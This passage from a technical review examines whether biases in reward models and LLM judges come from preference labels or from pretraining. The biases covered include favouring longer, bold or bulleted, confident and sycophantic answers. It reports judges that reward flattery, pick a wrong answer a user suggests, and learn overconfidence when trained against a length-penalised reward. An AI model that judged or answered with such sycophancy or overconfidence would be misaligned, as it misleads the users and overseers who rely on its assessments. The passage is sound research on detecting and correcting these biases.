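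Preference labels usually lean only modestly toward longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of human labels on web questions, and 59.6% in a set based on Stack Exchange votes. The longer answer won 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under contrasting instructions, such as to be helpful or unhelpful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% for a test set of Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

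Favoring longer answers is not in itself a bias, because longer answers may be better. Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. But the detailed answers also contained more information, so a fair judge might have ranked them the same way. The cause for concern is clearer in clinical comparisons, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers were longer even when they were no safer.

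### How a small lean becomes a firm preference

A slight preference for a feature in the labels can produce a reward model that almost always prefers that feature when answers differ in little else. Suppose answers with technical jargon win 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer contains jargon. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learned exactly this would add ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to the reward of any answer with jargon. In most real pairs, other differences outweigh 0.18. But if two answers are identical apart from the jargon, the model picks the version with jargon every time. A test on edited pairs can therefore show a 100% preference for jargon even when the model has reproduced its labels faithfully.

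The direction of a preference is a better clue to its origin than the strength of the preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting features in a collection of 700,000 labelled pairs. It then tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection, with answers that differed in only one feature.

| Feature | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | How often the reward model picks the version with the feature |
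|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model's preferences match the direction of its labels on all six features, including the two that were more common in rejected answers. Six matches would happen by chance only one time in 64. This is some of the best evidence that reward models learn style from labels, because preferences inherited from the starting model would be unlikely to match the labels so closely.

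The labels explain the strength of the reward model's preferences less well. Bold text and lists were each about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, yet the model favoured bold text far more consistently than lists.

The implicit reward of Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, also did not fully match its labels when Zhang and colleagues tested it in the same way. They describe its preferences as consistent with the labels, but it favoured exclamation marks, which were more common in the rejected answers, and disfavoured bold text, which was more common in the preferred ones. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend heavily on exact wording, which may explain the difference.

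Zhang and colleagues also removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of pairs labelled by GPT-4, then trained a reward model on the rest, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. On 200 test pairs for each feature, the model picked the bold version 57.5% of the time and the version with a list 51.0% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the rate for bold text to 88%. Adding the same proportion of pairs that favoured lists raised the rate for lists to 77.5%.

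A few hundred labels can therefore create a strong preference for a format. The 57.5% is more relevant to inheritance, because those labels contained no bold text. It may be partly chance, since 200 coin tosses would land at least that far from an even split about 4% of the time. If the preference is real, it could come from another feature that the labels favored, or from the starting model, which already used a lot of bold text in its own answers. Meta had tuned that model, so even an inherited preference for bold need not come from pretraining.

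### Five features, edited one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether judges and people react differently to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, because rewriting can also change other things, such as tone. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference.

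Four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and trained on Skywork labels, disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half the pairs for vagueness and jargon but on only about 15% for list structure, because people also favored lists. They favored sycophantic answers no more strongly than people did.

As prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

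Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer had list structure, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%, the figure used in the example above, which shows how the reward models could have learned a strong preference from labels that favoured jargon only slightly.

The preference for vague answers is harder to attribute to the labels. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices in the test, yet the reward models disagreed with those people on most pairs. The vague answers touched on many aspects of a question without going into detail, so the reward models may have learned to reward breadth. They may also have inherited the preference from their starting models. The four reward models shared labels but had different starting models, so separate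 results for each would help to distinguish these explanations, but the main comparison averages them.

To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, lowered the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left accuracy on RewardBench essentially unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the new labels pushed them too far against the features.

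The repair shows that targeted labels can change these preferences, but not where the preferences came from, because labels could also override preferences that a reward model got from pretraining.

### Balancing the labels by length

If length bias comes from labels that favor longer answers, balancing the labels should remove it. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 with reward models built on LLaMA 7B. They discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length difference. They then had each reward model score sets of eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length.

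| Labels | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, balanced labels | Correlation with length, original | Correlation with length, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The Stack Exchange result supports the view that the preference for length comes from the labels. The reward model could still tell good answers from bad ones, but it no longer favored longer ones. A chat model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for one trained with the original reward model, and a panel of simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. The WebGPT result is less informative, because a reward model with 52.6% accuracy has learned almost nothing, including about length.

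The correlation hardly changed on RLCD, possibly because reward models learn unevenly from their training pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap in reward between the two answers in each pair during training and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. When the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not that matched the label. A small number of easy pairs may therefore teach the model to reward length. Balancing equalises how many pairs favour longer and shorter answers, but not how easy those pairs are to learn. Data attribution, which traces verdicts back to training examples, can test this explanation more directly.

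A further experiment suggests that easy pairs are only part of the explanation. Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on roughly half of each dataset, keeping pairs on which the first model had low confidence. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

Correlated features could also preserve the bias. A reward model might give one point for each concrete example in an answer and ignore length. In the balanced training pairs, the answer with more examples would be longer half the time. But the chat model's own drafts might have no examples in 40 words, one in 60, two in 80 and three in 100, so their reward would correlate perfectly with length. Balancing removes the link between length and winning in the training pairs, but it can't control which features correlate with length in the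 answers the reward model scores later.

The third possibility is that the reward model inherits a tendency to favour length from its starting model. If LLaMA represents the difference between helpful and unhelpful answers partly as a difference in length, training on helpfulness labels will also lead the reward model to favour length, much as training on labels for detail led to a preference for warmth in the earlier toy example. Singhal and colleagues built all their reward models on LLaMA 7B, so their results can't separate this explanation from the other two. Repeating the RLCD experiment with several starting models would help, because an inherited tendency should vary with the starting model.

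Whatever its source, the preference for longer answers on RLCD could be weakened. In another experiment, the researchers added pairs that ranked a prompt's rejected answer above an answer that had won on a different prompt. This lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 without reducing accuracy. Winning answers tend to be longer, so the new pairs would usually have favoured the shorter answer, although the researchers did not design them to counter length bias.

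### Similar starting models, different labels

Released reward models allow a rough comparison of the effects of the starting model and the labels. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had a language model shorten the better answer in each of 291 pairs and lengthen the worse one, changing the content as little as possible. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the edit. In a similar test, they made the worse answer's formatting more attractive.

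| Reward model | Starting model | Verdicts flipped by length | Verdicts flipped by formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, second generation | Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Skywork, second generation | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Skywork, first generation | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.2% | 35.2% |

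Within the second generation of Skywork models, replacing Qwen with Llama changes the length figure by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. The four reward models built on the same pretrained Llama differ by up to 23 points. Differences in pretraining can't explain that gap, but differences in labels may not explain all of it, because the developers also used different training methods and some started from models that had been tuned further after pretraining.

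Zhou and colleagues nevertheless suggest that length and formatting biases are hard to remove from judges because the judges acquired them in pretraining. They did not test this, and preference labels explain their figures better. Their comparison can't exclude a weaker tendency that all pretrained models share. Length edits flipped some verdicts of every reward model in the table, though some of those edits may have made the longer answer slightly better.

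In the same benchmark, Qwen3 8B, used as a prompted judge, lost 41.2% of its correct verdicts to the length edit, while the Skywork reward model built on it lost 12.5%. The tasks differ, since a prompted judge reads both answers together and a reward model scores them separately. Even so, a length bias in a starting model's verdicts evidently does not always persist through reward training.

### Length bias in prompted judges

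Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4, as a judge in 2024, favored longer answers mainly because they carried more information. They had GPT-4 write answers of various lengths and compare them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time, and the win rate rose to 63% at 541 words and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913. When they instead repeated an ordinary answer three times, its win rate dropped below 50%.

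More recent results vary with the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench and found a length bias of at most 0.010, roughly a tenth of the effects in studies from 2023, but it cautions that other tasks may differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges still favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Some of the answers in that study were padded with filler, which may reveal a bias that ordinary answers do not. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

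We can learn little about pretraining from these differences. Developers had already trained all these judges to follow instructions, and many developers now know that users and benchmarks penalise padding.

### Five strong reward models in 2026

Length bias can also favour shorter answers. Fein and colleagues also tested their five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa model did better with the padded version, showing the usual bias towards length. Several newer models did worse with it, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

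Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which the developers had curated to remove the preference for length. If reward models inherit a preference for long answers, labels can reverse it, at least on maths problems.

Two other biases appeared in all five models. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%, so the models rewarded confidence even when doubt would have been reasonable. They also rewarded agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the model chose the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

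The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, but this sycophancy rate was 24% for the one built on Qwen3 8B, 31% for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for the one built on Qwen3 0.6B. The starting model therefore still had some influence after the same training, though its size mattered more than its family. The comparison is not exact, because each model was tested only on the questions it could answer.

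To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations of answers with the feature and of answers without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every answer's representation before the final layer scored it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

For example, if long answers average (3, 2) and short ones (1, 2), the direction p is (1, 0), and the correction sets the first number to zero for every answer. The correction reduced the biases towards length and confidence. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 69.3% after the length correction, compared with 70.1% before. The correction failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

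This kind of correction works on the finished reward model regardless of how the bias arose, so its success doesn't show whether the bias came from the labels or from pretraining.

### When one bias gives way to another

Training that reduces one bias can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had trained further on data designed to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

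Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced a similar effect deliberately. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170 and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither stated confidence nor open-ended accuracy.

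Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence go together in a model's answers, so when a penalty stops the model from earning a high reward through one feature, training pushes it towards another. Shorter answers have less room for doubt, and reward models already give confident answers higher scores. The penalty was also severe. At its strongest it deducted 8 points per 100 tokens, while the same reward model scored better answers only about 9 points above worse ones on average in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, so a milder penalty might have done less damage.

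They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or gone too far. The outcome also depends on the chat model trained against the corrected reward, because training multiplies that model's original probabilities. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out the last two outcomes. One published method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. Developers rely on this within-prompt comparison when they pick the best of several drafts.

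Pretraining therefore has an indirect role even where labels cause the original bias. The chat model's habits influence which features accompany short answers, and so which bias replaces the one a developer removes.

### Before any preference labels

The direct way to test whether length bias comes from pretraining would be to measure it in a model that has never been trained on preference labels. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement, either for a purely pretrained checkpoint or across the training stages of an open model.

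Log-probability gives no neutral measure of a preference for length. Suppose a ten-token answer averages −1.0 per token and a padded version of 30 tokens averages −0.6. The totals are −10 and −18, so the short answer has the higher total but the lower average.

The closest studies track other tendencies through the training stages of OLMo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that instruction tuning roughly doubled the overall bias of the 7-billion-parameter model, to 35.8%. About half of that bias was therefore already present in the pretrained model. Preference training then raised the overall bias to 46.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.5%. These figures are not specific to length.

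*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found, by contrast, that the 32-billion-parameter models' preference for harmless options stayed flat through pretraining and instruction tuning, then jumped when the developers trained the chat version on preference labels. The effect of preference training depended on what the labels compared. The preference never appeared in the reasoning version, whose labels ranked the quality of reasoning rather than the behaviour of an assistant.

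OLMo 3 would also suit a test of length bias, because its preference labels had the usual bias towards longer answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes this bias in the unfiltered data and says that controlling for length during preference training made the model's answers much shorter. A researcher could train a reward model from the pretrained checkpoint on length-balanced labels, then measure how often it prefers a padded answer to a concise one with the same content. If it strongly preferred padding, length bias in the labels would be an unlikely cause, though other features correlated with length could still be responsible. Repeating the test from the instruction-tuned checkpoint would show how much instruction tuning adds to the preference for padding before any preference labels are used.

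## Reading preferences from a model's internal states

A model that has only been pretrained often does no better than chance when asked which of two answers is better, so its verdicts reveal little about what it learned from its corpus. Researchers can instead examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. If the activations for good and bad answers already differ consistently after pretraining, training on preference labels doesn't have to create that distinction from scratch.

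### A probe on the difference between two answers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. To build one for preferences, they run the model on a prompt followed by answer A, then on the same prompt followed by answer B. Each time they record the activations of one layer, either at the last token or averaged over many tokens. With h_A and h_B for the two recordings, a linear probe estimates

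P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · (h_A − h_B)))

Training a linear probe on labelled pairs changes only its weights, w. The probe uses the Bradley–Terry rule with w · h as the reward, so it works like a reward model in which only the final layer is trained, as in the earlier toy examples.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that w · (h_A − h_B) equals w · h_A − w · h_B, where w is the probe's weights and h_A and h_B are the model's internal states for the two answers. So although the probe is trained on differences, it scores each answer separately and subtracts one score from the other. Its success therefore can't show whether the model represents preference as a comparison or as a property of each answer.

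Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims about a judge:

- The preferred answer can be decoded from the activations. A probe tests this.
- The activations affect the verdict. Testing this means changing them and checking whether the verdict changes too.
- The judge used the decoded information when it reached its verdict.

The third claim does not follow from the first two. A probe might detect British spelling in an answer, and a large artificial push along the "British spelling" direction might change the verdict, even if ordinary spelling differences never do. Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence for the first two claims and leave the third open.

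### How 95% became 65%

Probing results are easy to inflate, as Kirin's preprint shows. Its first version tested probes on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human-labelled dialogues. It reported that a small network given a 2.6-billion-parameter model's activations picked the human-preferred answer 95.2% of the time, and that a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. After corrections, the figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

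The network's test had always put the preferred answer first. When Kirin repeated it, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the preferred answer second, because the network favoured whichever answer came first in 76% of pairs. The remedy is to score each pair in both orders. If s(A, B) is the network's score when A comes first, and a positive score favours the first answer, the part that depends on content is

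½ × [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

Suppose A is the preferred answer, s(A, B) is 1.5 and s(B, A) is 2.0. The original test counts this pair as correct because 1.5 is positive, but the content score is −0.25, so the network favours B.

The linear probe had a different problem, a leak between its training and test sets. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference h_A − h_B and its exact negative, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe that fits the first row automatically gets the second one right. Another probe, which labelled single answers, scored only 21.75% because most test answers had their partner in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The first version cited this low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison. Keeping each pair entirely in the training set or entirely in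 the test set fixes both errors.

The second version introduced an error in the opposite direction, which lowered the linear probe's accuracy by four to five points. It cut off the ends of long dialogues, the only place where the two texts differ, so about 8% of test pairs became identical and counted as wrong answers.

Some signal remains after all these corrections. Choosing the longer answer is right on 51.8% of the linear probe's test pairs, about ten points lower than the probe's accuracy.

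### Preference information before and after tuning

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tests whether this signal exists before any preference training. It uses probes trained on the pretrained and preference-tuned versions of three models, normally with only 500 labelled pairs. The table shows accuracy on HH-RLHF and on Nectar, a dataset in which an AI model ranked the answers.

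| Model | HH-RLHF, pretrained | HH-RLHF, tuned | Nectar, pretrained | Nectar, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 57.7% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 61.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 59.4% | 75.3% | 76.3% |

Tuning made almost no difference to accuracy. The two versions of a model never differed by more than 2.1 points on any collection, and on a third collection, UltraFeedback, every accuracy was between 60% and 63%. Kirin's second version reports a similar result for another model, with 55.5% for the base model and 56.5% for a tuned one, although the truncation error lowered both figures.

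A pretrained model might do well because its corpus contained the labelled data. To check this, Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar appeared. The probe still reached 78.3%, which memorised labels can't explain.

Answer length could explain part of the probe's accuracy. The probe's mistakes on Nectar tended to involve answers of different lengths, and Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that training on length-controlled pairs may reduce this bias. Until someone trains a probe that way, the figures above 75% are uncertain evidence that pretrained models represent quality.

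A probe that scores 60% on HH-RLHF still has room for improvement, although Galatolo and Beloucif argue that this is near the ceiling because human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. A probe can match one annotator more often than two annotators match each other. If each annotator independently gives the right label with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.63 when q is about 0.75. A perfect probe would then match a single annotator about 75% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models, with every weight trained, reached 69% on human labels for helpful dialogue.

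The results were different on PRISM, a collection of preferences from people of many backgrounds, with information about each person. Preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations in the pretrained model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the version its developer had tuned. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences unlike those it was based on, which would make aligned models poor judges for many groups.

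If so, some of a judge's cultural bias comes from later training that removes distinctions the pretrained model could make. But the distance between averages is a poor measure of what a probe can decode. On the standard collections, tuning increased that distance by up to 40%, while probe accuracy hardly changed. The shrinking distance on PRISM might also have little effect on accuracy. It also does not show how the tuned model's verdicts compare with the preferences of the people in PRISM.

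The method of preference training also affects how easily probes can decode preferences. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three models and trained probes before and after. DPO made preferences harder to decode in Llama and Qwen, as did ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary imitation training. KTO, which learns from separate good and bad answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made them easier to decode. PPO and SimPO changed little.

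These comparisons don't isolate pretraining, because the "base" models were public instruction-tuned versions. Some of the losses may also reflect general damage to the models. ORPO lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12, so the model had probably stopped representing other things well too.

### When the verdict is wrong and the probe is right

A judge's activations can contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better. Averaged over both answer orders, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

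Much of that success could come from choosing the shorter answer, which gets about 80% of these pairs right. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. Surface features thus account for 16 of the 39 points separating the probe from the verdict, and the rest may depend on content or on unmeasured surface features.

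The gain varied greatly between benchmarks. The table compares a classifier that uses only length with the judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, and with the probes.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
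| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the accuracy of length alone and the gain from a simpler probe was 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute this to probes helping where surface features mislead the verdict. The correlation could also arise because probes gain most where the labels follow a rule that is easy to learn. The probes were trained on labels from the same benchmark, so on LLMBar they could learn that the shorter answer usually wins, while the judges were not given those labels. The 68.6% result suggests that learning such a rule doesn't fully explain the gain, at least on LLMBar.

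Probing also gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. On two such benchmarks in Indian languages, both the judges' and the probes' scores had almost no correlation with human scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted that probing wouldn't help here, because a single answer isn't compared with another of a different length. But probing would also have failed to help if the activations contained little usable information about the human scores.

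A small judge's verdicts can score far below a probe of its activations, even on ordinary data. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the tuned Qwen 3 0.6B's verdicts scored 49.8% on Nectar, while the probe scored 76.3%. With Gemma 3 4B, the verdicts scored 85.0% and the probe 79.4%, so a linear probe can also miss information that a judge uses. All these judges had further training after pretraining, so the gap between activations and verdicts is weak evidence about pretraining.

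### Editing the activations

To test whether activations affect the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram edited them in 41 of the judges. In one method, called patching, they replaced one layer's activations with those from a run on a different input and checked whether the verdict changed. Patching first flipped the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. Applying the model's own output layer to the activations only revealed the verdict at about 91%. The middle layers therefore contain information that determines the verdict, in a form that only later layers turn into an answer.

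Other edits traced particular biases to specific parts of the model. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing a direction associated with length changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. But the judges agreed with people no more often than before, so removing the bias was not enough to make their verdicts reflect the preference information the probes had found.

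These edits show that position and length information affect verdicts, but not whether the judge uses the direction a preference probe finds. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They removed the probe's direction from the last token's activations at every layer, using the same kind of projection that Fein and colleagues used to correct reward models. The verdicts of five Gemma and Llama models on MT-Bench hardly changed, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) moving by at most 0.03.

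Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not use these directions when judging. The evidence is not conclusive, because several directions may carry the same information, and removing one leaves the others in place. The edit also left the activations of earlier tokens unchanged.

Cause and effect is clearer in reward models. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines one built on GPT-J, an early open model, and trained on HH-RLHF. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses, even though a link can be helpful.

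The post suggests that most such features already exist after pretraining, but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. A reader then counted web addresses in the preference data and found "https://" only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected one in 940. The model may well have learned to recognise web addresses in pretraining, but it probably penalises them because of the labels.

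### What a supervised probe cannot show

The web addresses illustrate the main objection to using probes as evidence of inherited preferences. A supervised probe learns from labels, so it shows which distinctions a model can draw after pretraining, but not which answers pretraining makes a judge favour.

The probe's 79% accuracy on pretrained Llama shows that the model represents a difference between preferred and rejected answers, but the accuracy would be the same if the model had no tendency to favour either. Swapping every label in Nectar would change the trained weights from w to −w, and the probe would predict the swapped labels exactly as well as it predicted the originals.

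Probes' poor transfer to new benchmarks also suggests that much of what they learn is specific to their labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram tested probes on benchmarks they had not been trained on, the probes beat the judges' verdicts on only one of eight. If the probes had detected a general preference that was missing from the verdicts, they should have transferred better.

Information already available in a model's internal states still affects how many labels a developer needs. Galatolo and Beloucif used a probe trained on 500 human labels to label up to 50,000 further pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained chat models on those pairs with DPO. For four of the five models, this worked better than training directly on the 500 labels. Direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to match this. Existing representations therefore reduced the need for extra labels, but the 500 labels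 still determined which answers counted as better.

Supervised probes could provide evidence of inherited preferences if researchers tested them on differences that the labels don't cover. For example, they could train probes on the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma with the same helpfulness labels, then compare how the probes score agency and communion words. Neither model would have had any tuning, so a difference between the probes would have to come from pretraining or chance.

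### Finding a direction without labels

Maiya and colleagues also built probes that use no labels. They put two items in a prompt, such as two summaries of an article, and ended it with a statement that the better one is either "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". For each ending, they recorded the activations at the final token and subtracted that ending's average across all questions. They then took the difference between the two results. Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2", so what remains should largely reflect which choice the model treats as correct.

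They then found the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. Suppose four questions give the differences (2.0, 0.3), (−2.1, 0.1), (1.9, −0.2) and (−1.8, −0.2). Nearly all the variation is in the first number, which is positive for the first and third questions and negative for the second and fourth. If the direction tracks the model's judgement, the model judges Choice 1 better in one group and Choice 2 better in the other. The calculation does not determine which group is which, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "better".

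On tasks covering text quality and common sense, these probes matched human judgements better than prompted verdicts did for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B. They also transferred well between tasks. With Llama 3.1 70B, an unsupervised probe built on news summaries chose the right endings for short stories with an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for a supervised one. The unsupervised directions from six datasets were similar, apart from their sign, while the supervised ones had little in common. Supervised probes evidently learn more that is specific to each set of labels, and the unsupervised method finds something closer to a general judgement of which choice is correct.

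This answers part of the objection, since the probe was fitted without labels. But the task required the models to answer questions, so Maiya and colleagues used only models that had undergone further training after pretraining, usually including preference training. That preference training may have made the direction prominent.

### Judgements elicited from pretrained models

A stronger test has to start from purely pretrained models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation, which has a pretrained model label a dataset itself. It looks for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

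U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the dataset contains two pairs of answers, each in both orders, which makes four statements of the form "A is more helpful than B". With α = 1, a sensible labelling in which the model predicts each label with probability 0.9 scores 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. A random labelling, with probabilities of 0.5, scores −2.77. Labelling every statement true might raise the probabilities to 0.95, but each pair would then contradict itself, so the score would be −0.21 − 2 = −2.21, which is still lower than the sensible labelling's score.

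Trying every labelling would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels (usually eight) and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor starting points. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods in which the pretrained model acts as a prior. In this account, the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under that model.

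Wen and colleagues applied the algorithm to the pretrained Llama 3 70B, using comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. A model fine-tuned on the resulting labels agreed more often with the majority vote of four people than one fine-tuned on crowdsourced human labels. They also had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a chat assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

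The swapped-label argument is weaker here. A completely reversed set of labels would also contain no contradictions, so only the pretrained model's association between the answers and the words "more helpful and harmless" can favour the correct version. Once a person has named the quality to look for, the direction of the preference comes from pretraining. People give a prompted judge the same kind of instruction.

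Some preferences cannot be elicited this way. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than chance because the model didn't already associate good poems with mentioning the sun, so that preference would have to come entirely from labels. For helpfulness, by contrast, the pretrained model could supply most of what labels usually teach. This doesn't show how much of an ordinary judge's preference for helpfulness comes from pretraining, because training on labels could reinforce, change or override what the model had already learned.

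Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the same algorithm to moral judgements in four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the models' labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time. When asked directly, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than chance.

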